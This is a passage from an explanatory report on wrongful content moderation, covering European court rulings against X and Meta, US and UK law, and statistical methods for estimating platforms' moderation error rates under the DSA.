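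The Court of Justice also said that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the interests of both sides. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did this in Mekić's case on 14 April 2026. X had blacked out large parts of the notes it gave him from Guano, its internal record of actions taken on accounts. According to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026), he had received only about 10% of his data.

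The judges read the full notes and rejected most of X's objections, as ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains. For example, X couldn't show why telling Mekić how it had labelled his content would help anyone get around its systems. The judges let X withhold the names of employees. They also let it withhold the exact times of automated actions, because bot operators could use them to learn how quickly X's defences react. This is a sensible compromise, because Mekić learns what X recorded about him without X revealing the details most useful to an attacker.

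Van Bruggen told parliament that the ruling applies existing law rather than reinterpreting it. Other users should therefore be able to rely on the same right, but Mekić took two and a half years to enforce it over a five-day restriction. He is also a legal expert, and few wrongly flagged people would have his knowledge or patience.

Courts can award larger sums. In June 2024 the Ghent Court of Appeal in Belgium ordered Meta to compensate a politician for secretly reducing the reach of his Facebook page in 2021. Leerssen identifies him as Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, and the amount as €27,279.03. Stolle (2024), in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*, says Vandendriessche had paid for advertisements to reach his own followers. The court held that the hidden demotion had a significant effect on him under Article 22,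 but that deleting individual posts and adding warnings did not. The student probably couldn't use Article 22 over one Halloween photo, but a beautician who lost an account and clients with it might succeed.

The court examined four groups of deleted posts and found that three had broken Facebook's rules. The exception was a group about a terrorist attack. It still considered all the deletions unlawful, because Meta hadn't properly told users about its automated decisions. So a user can win such a case even if the platform was right about the content. Vandendriessche also claimed that the demotion had continued after 2021, but he couldn't prove it. The court was convinced by Meta's reply that his lower reach could have other causes, including a general change to its ranking.

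Data protection law can also lead to more wrongful removals. In its Russmedia ruling of December 2025, the Court of Justice held an online marketplace responsible under the GDPR for a fake advertisement that offered sexual services in a woman's name. *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (Keller, 2026) warns that the ruling gives platforms an incentive to remove far more lawful content. The woman deserved protection, but a platform that risks liability for every post it fails to catch has a strong reason to lower its threshold for removing posts.

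### The United States and the United Kingdom

Mekić would probably have lost in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which *The First Amendment and Global Online Speech* describes as "granting broad immunity", protects platforms from most lawsuits over other people's content. Courts have applied it when platforms remove posts or close accounts as well as when they leave them up. The First Amendment doesn't help users either, because it protects free speech only against the government, not against private companies. Platforms can rely on it themselves. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform exercises its own freedom of expression when it selects and arranges posts for a feed.

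American users sometimes sue for breach of contract instead. They may win if the company broke a specific promise, but most platforms' terms let them remove content or accounts largely as they see fit. The Amsterdam court refused to apply such a clause. Mark, the father whose photos Google flagged, would have faced another obstacle, because US law limits companies' liability for reporting suspected abuse to NCMEC.

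This protection has a reasonable justification. TikTok removed 184 million videos in one quarter, so if only one removal in 100,000 led to a lawsuit, it would face more than 1,800 new cases every three months. A large company could afford to defend them, but a small forum might stop moderating or close. But the protection also means that an innocent person whose internal appeal fails usually has nowhere to go except the press.

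The United Kingdom requires platforms to deal with complaints but gives users no equivalent of Article 21. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, people must be able to complain if a service removes their content as illegal or suspends them for posting it. They must also be able to complain if a service misjudges their age and blocks them from seeing something. Services must tell users that they can sue for breach of contract if a removal or ban violates the service's own terms. The regulator, Ofcom, checks whether companies have proper procedures but doesn't settle individual disputes. The former teacher in London whom Meta twice banned from Instagram therefore couldn't have asked Ofcom to overturn either ban.

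## Measuring how often platforms are wrong

A platform's error rate is the share of all its decisions that were wrong. The number of appeals is a poor estimate of this rate because people contest only some decisions, and how many they contest depends on how easy it is to appeal, how much they have lost and whether they expect to win. The reversal rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that the platform overturns, is also a poor estimate, because people who appeal differ from those who don't and platforms reject some justified appeals.

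### How rarely people contest automated claims

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploads with music and films that rights holders have supplied. When it finds a match, it makes a claim on behalf of the rights holder, who can then block the video, take its advertising revenue or track its views. According to YouTube's first copyright transparency report, Content ID made more than 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about 0.5% of them and won 60% of those disputes.

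That makes about 2.2 million successful disputes, or 0.3% of all claims. If the undisputed claims were wrong as often as the disputed ones, there would have been 433 million wrong claims. The true number is probably much closer to 2.2 million, since many uploaders know they used somebody else's song. But some uploaders with a good case also don't dispute the claim, because they may not care about a few cents of advertising revenue or may fear that a dispute will escalate into a formal removal request and a copyright strike.

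Even the 60% doesn't measure how often the software was wrong. The rights holder, not YouTube, answers the dispute first, and the claim lapses if they don't answer within 30 days. Some uploaders therefore win without anyone judging their video, while others lose because their opponent rejected their argument. If neither side backs down, the dispute can go to court. An uploader can also win even though the software matched the song correctly, for instance because they had a licence.

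Changes in appeal figures can still be a sign that a platform is making more mistakes. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled within a quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. Meta had probably begun to remove more innocent posts, although more generous reviewers could also explain the increase. The figures don't show what share of the 66.6 million actions was wrong.

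### Checking a random sample

The direct method is to have experts judge a random sample of decisions. Suppose a platform's software removed 10 million posts in six months. The platform picks 1,000 of these at random and mixes them with posts that stayed up, so that the experts don't know which posts were removed. If they conclude that 940 of the 1,000 removed posts broke a rule, the estimated precision, or share of removals that were correct, is 94%.

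Another sample would give a slightly different result. The usual formula for the margin of error, with a precision of p and a sample of n decisions, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000) = 0.015

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 92.5% to 95.5%. If the platform repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true precision. Across all 10 million removals, this interval corresponds to between 450,000 and 750,000 wrong removals.

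The margin would be almost the same if the platform had removed 100 million posts, because it depends on the sample size. Experts would have to check four times as many decisions to halve it. The formula fails when precision is close to 100%. If the experts found no mistakes, the formula would give a margin of zero, even though they could easily find none when the true error rate was 0.3%, or 30,000 wrong removals.

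An average error rate over all posts can hide a high rate in one language. Checking 1,000 removals in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 2,000 hours at five minutes each, or roughly one person's work for a year. TikTok has 3,738 moderators for the EU, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). Cost is therefore not a good reason for a large platform to skip this check, even if two experts judge every post.

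Davy compares unreported moderation errors to unreported crimes. Criminologists have to estimate those from surveys of victims, whereas a platform has a record of every decision and can sample those records.

### Why recall is harder to measure

To measure recall, a platform has to find the violations it missed, which are scattered among everything it left up. If 0.05% of posts break a rule, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain one violation or none. Experts would have to review about 200,000 posts to find 100 violations. If the software had caught 80 of those, the recall estimate would be 80%, with an interval from about 72% to 88%. This would take 200 times as much work as the precision estimate and give a much less exact result.

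A platform can reduce the work by looking where it expects to find misses. For example, 1 million posts might score just below the threshold and 99 million far below it. If experts check 1,000 from each group and find 100 violations in the first and one in the second, scaling up gives estimates of 100,000 misses in the first group and 99,000 in the second.

The second estimate depends on a single post, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2,500 to 550,000. Most of the uncertainty about recall therefore comes from posts the classifier labeled harmless. Skipping them would make the estimate look more precise but would leave out the violations the classifier is worst at detecting.

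### When the experts make the same mistake

Random sampling doesn't help if the experts misapply the rule in the same way as the software. Suppose a platform's internal guidance wrongly treats convincing stage make-up as real wounds. Among 1,000 sampled removals, the experts find 60 mistakes but wrongly approve another 50 removals of Halloween photos and film stills. They report a precision of 94%, but the true figure is 89%, well outside their confidence interval. A larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

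Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that such a shared misreading also lowers the number of successful appeals, because the people who decide appeals follow the same guidance. Both sources of evidence would then make the platform look more accurate than it is. Something like this could easily have happened at Meta, where some reviewers didn't understand Palestinian Arabic well.

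Platforms can reduce the risk by using outside experts, including people who know the relevant dialect or community, and by regularly adding new test cases with known answers. These steps don't establish whether the rule itself is fair, which was the real dispute over the Moscow attack posts.

### What successful appeals can prove

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose using appeals to set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, even though appeals aren't representative. The total must be at least the number of removals that a platform reverses because they were wrong, though there may be many others that nobody appealed.

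In the paper's example, a platform makes 1 million removals and has promised that at most 3% of them, or 30,000, will be wrong. It then reverses 47,000, so at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform has missed its target, regardless of the result of its own audit.

Some reversals may not be genuine. A reviewer might have restored a post by mistake or out of goodwill. To get back within the limit of 30,000, the platform would have to show that at least 17,000 of the 47,000 reversals, or 36.2%, were of this kind. In general, with D removals, R reversals and a permitted error rate b, the platform has missed its target unless the share of reversals that weren't genuine is at least

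1 − bD / R = 1 − 30,000 / 47,000 = 36.2%

The number of decisions reversed on appeal is a minimum count of a platform's mistakes, even if the people who appeal are unusual. If only the angriest users appeal, the platform will discover fewer of its mistakes, so the count will be too low rather than too high. The count is also a valid minimum before the last appeal has come in. A platform heading for 47,000 reversals will pass 30,000 when about 64% of them have been made.

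The argument does rest on several assumptions:

- Every reversal must concern one of the million removals, and each may count only once. A platform that counts all reversals in a calendar quarter will include some that concern older removals.
- The second reviewer must have had the same evidence and applied the same rule equally strictly. The method doesn't work for a platform that restores posts whenever it is in doubt.
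- The platform must have set its target in advance, for this particular group of removals, and without deriving it from appeals.

Mismatched records will probably be the most common reason for an apparent breach. For example, a platform's list of restored posts may combine successful appeals with posts it restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier. The mismatch is still a problem, because a platform that can't match its reversals to its removals doesn't know which decisions its published precision describes.

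Counting only reversals based on the same evidence excludes some people who were plainly wronged. If the student wins an appeal by explaining that the cuts are make-up, the reversal doesn't count because the reviewer has learned something new, even though the photo never broke the rule. The text box that Meta has to add to its appeals could therefore help many users but also make this method miss more of Meta's errors.

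A low number of reversals doesn't show that a platform makes few mistakes. If 100,000 of the million removals were wrong, but only 2% of the people wrongly affected appealed and half of those won, there would be 1,000 reversals. That is 0.1% of removals, far below the 3% target, even though 10% of removals were wrong. A platform could produce this result deliberately by hiding the appeal button or rejecting more appeals. If users could appeal only 2% of the removals, reversals could never exceed 3%. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as uninformative rather than as a pass.

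The paper shows why comparing the reversals with the platform's own audit, instead of a target, reveals little about quality. If the audit is sound, the upper end of its confidence interval will normally lie above the true number of errors, while the number of reversals lies below that true number. An alarm therefore usually means that the audit or the records are faulty. If the true error rate tripled and the audit correctly recorded this, there would be no alarm.

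User reports allow a similar calculation for recall. Suppose the platform removes 1 million posts, and user reports later lead it to remove another 140,000 that it had wrongly left up. Even if all the original removals were correct, it caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, or 88%, so a claim of 95% recall would be false. This calculation works only if the 1 million includes every removal under the rule, because otherwise the total would omit violations that another system caught.

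The paper is purely theoretical, and the authors haven't tried the method on any platform's records. They concede that reversals might stay far below the target everywhere, in which case the precision check would be valid but of little use.

### What the DSA makes platforms publish

Article 15 of the DSA requires companies to report how much content they restricted, how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. They must also report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. Article 24 also requires platforms to report disputes before outside bodies and suspensions of users who misuse the service. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators by language.

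Davy argues that the DSA mostly requires platforms to publish the wrong figures. He distinguishes operational metrics, such as the number of removals and appeals, from evaluation metrics, such as precision and recall, which require somebody to judge whether decisions were right. Companies use evaluation metrics internally, but the DSA largely adopted the operational metrics they already published voluntarily. In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook had recommended publishing precision and recall. The DSA's one exception is that companies must report the accuracy of their automated systems, but Davy considers what they have reported "essentially meaningless".

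Part of this criticism is out of date. Meta has published its precision since December 2025, and a standard EU form now covers the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals, and the method behind them. The first reports using it came out in February 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the common format also makes it possible to check the reports against the database of statements of reasons.

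But the form covers only automated removals, so it leaves out human moderators' errors. It also doesn't define a correct decision. As Agarwal and colleagues note, a platform can have experts check a random sample of decisions, or it can count every decision as correct unless a complaint overturned it. The second method takes almost no work, and a platform that uses it can improve its score by rejecting more complaints.

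### TikTok's 97.6%

TikTok reported that it removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU from July to December 2025. According to Social Media Today, its automated systems acted on 93.8% of "all violating content" without human review, and 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". If 93.8% of the removals were automated and the 97.6% figure applies to all of them, about 2.5 million removals were wrong (112 million × 0.938 × 0.024), or almost 14,000 a day.

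TikTok defines precision as the share of automated decisions that were "confirmed as correct", but this definition doesn't specify who confirmed them or how. In an earlier DSA report, TikTok (2023) wrote that it considered the outcomes of user appeals the relevant measure of its automated moderation. If it still used this measure in 2025, the 97.6% would include every wrong removal that nobody appealed, and the 2.5 million would be a minimum.

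TikTok's figures are also hard to compare with those in its previous report. For the first half of 2025, it reported 27.8 million removals and an "accuracy rate" of 99.2%, which would mean about 220,000 mistakes. Reported removals then quadrupled in six months, although the number of EU users grew by only about 5%. TikTok may have removed far more, counted differently or both. Accuracy and precision are different measures, so the figures don't show that its mistakes increased more than tenfold.

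TikTok's worldwide totals show how the reversal method could help. Over the same six months, TikTok removed about 380 million videos and reinstated 17.3 million, or 4.6%. These totals add the quarterly figures from Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* and Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If 97.6% of those removals had been correct, only about 9.1 million would have been wrong, and TikTok would have reinstated nearly twice as many videos as it had wrongly removed.

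The 97.6% covers automated decisions in the EU, so this doesn't disprove it. The worldwide total includes about 41 million videos that automation didn't take down, and human moderators may have made many of the mistakes. Some reinstated videos were probably removed before July. Testing the figure properly would require the number of reversals among the removals it covers.

### What the first standardised reports reveal

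Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first standardised reports of eight large platforms. Most claim nearly perfect results. The last column of this table is a calculation from the other three, explained below:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
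| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Readers can calculate how common violations were in a platform's test material from its accuracy, precision and recall. For every 1,000 violations, TikTok's software would catch 938, miss 62 and wrongly flag 23 harmless items, for a total of 85 errors. An accuracy of 91.8% means that errors make up 8.2% of all items, so there must have been about 1,037 items for every 1,000 violations. About 96% of the items in TikTok's test therefore broke a rule.

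TikTok removes only about 0.5% of the videos people upload worldwide, so its figures, including a recall of 93.8%, can't describe ordinary uploads. They most likely cover only content that TikTok eventually removed. The recall is also identical to the share of violating content that its systems handled without human review. If the figures do cover only removed content, this "recall" measures how much of that content software handled on its own, and violations that neither software nor people noticed wouldn't lower it.

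Facebook and YouTube seem to have measured recall on something closer to ordinary content, where violations are rare, which may be why their recall looks so much worse than TikTok's. By Facebook's own figures, its software misses almost half of violations. YouTube's catches only 1.5 in 1,000, perhaps because YouTube counts only violations that software removed without a human reviewer. These figures don't show that TikTok's software is 600 times as good as YouTube's at finding violations.

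Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same material. The same calculation gives 111 errors for every 1,000 violations, but with an accuracy of 84%, 111 errors would mean only about 690 items in total, which is fewer than the violations alone. Rounding can't explain the gap. Snapchat reported its figures by country, so the overall values may be averages that are inconsistent with each other.

Meta's EU reports put its precision at 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram. Its worldwide figures for the third quarter of 2025 were more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Both sets could be right, because the EU figures cover only automated removals in one region. But Instagram has the lower figure worldwide and the higher one in the EU, and Meta should be able to explain why.

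The breakdown by language is patchy too. Of the eight platforms, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, which can hide errors in minority languages, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content, and many photos contain no language.

Even the number of decisions is uncertain. YouTube reported taking almost 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, but the EU's database contains only 170,000. Snapchat reported 19.8 million, compared with 690,000 in the database. The two sources should agree, and until they do, outsiders can't reliably use an error rate to estimate how many people the errors affect.

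### Making the figures testable

Some of these problems would be easy to fix. Trujillo and colleagues recommend checking reports automatically before publication. If platforms had also been required to publish the four counts behind their percentages (true and false positives, true and false negatives), a simple program could have rejected Snapchat's figures. Readers could also have seen at once that TikTok's test contained hardly any harmless content.

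Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to set targets for precision and recall in advance, and to publish them with the number of reversals and confirmed misses. The DSA makes companies report their accuracy but doesn't make them commit to any particular level, so reversals can't show that a company has fallen short of a target. Agarwal and colleagues admit that companies would be tempted to choose targets they were sure to meet, and suggest requiring them to publish the targets they use internally and explain any change.

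A platform that had to meet only a precision target could do so by removing only the most obvious violations. It therefore also needs a recall target, measured on ordinary content by people who haven't seen the software's decision. The European Commission discussed the reports and the database with large platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.
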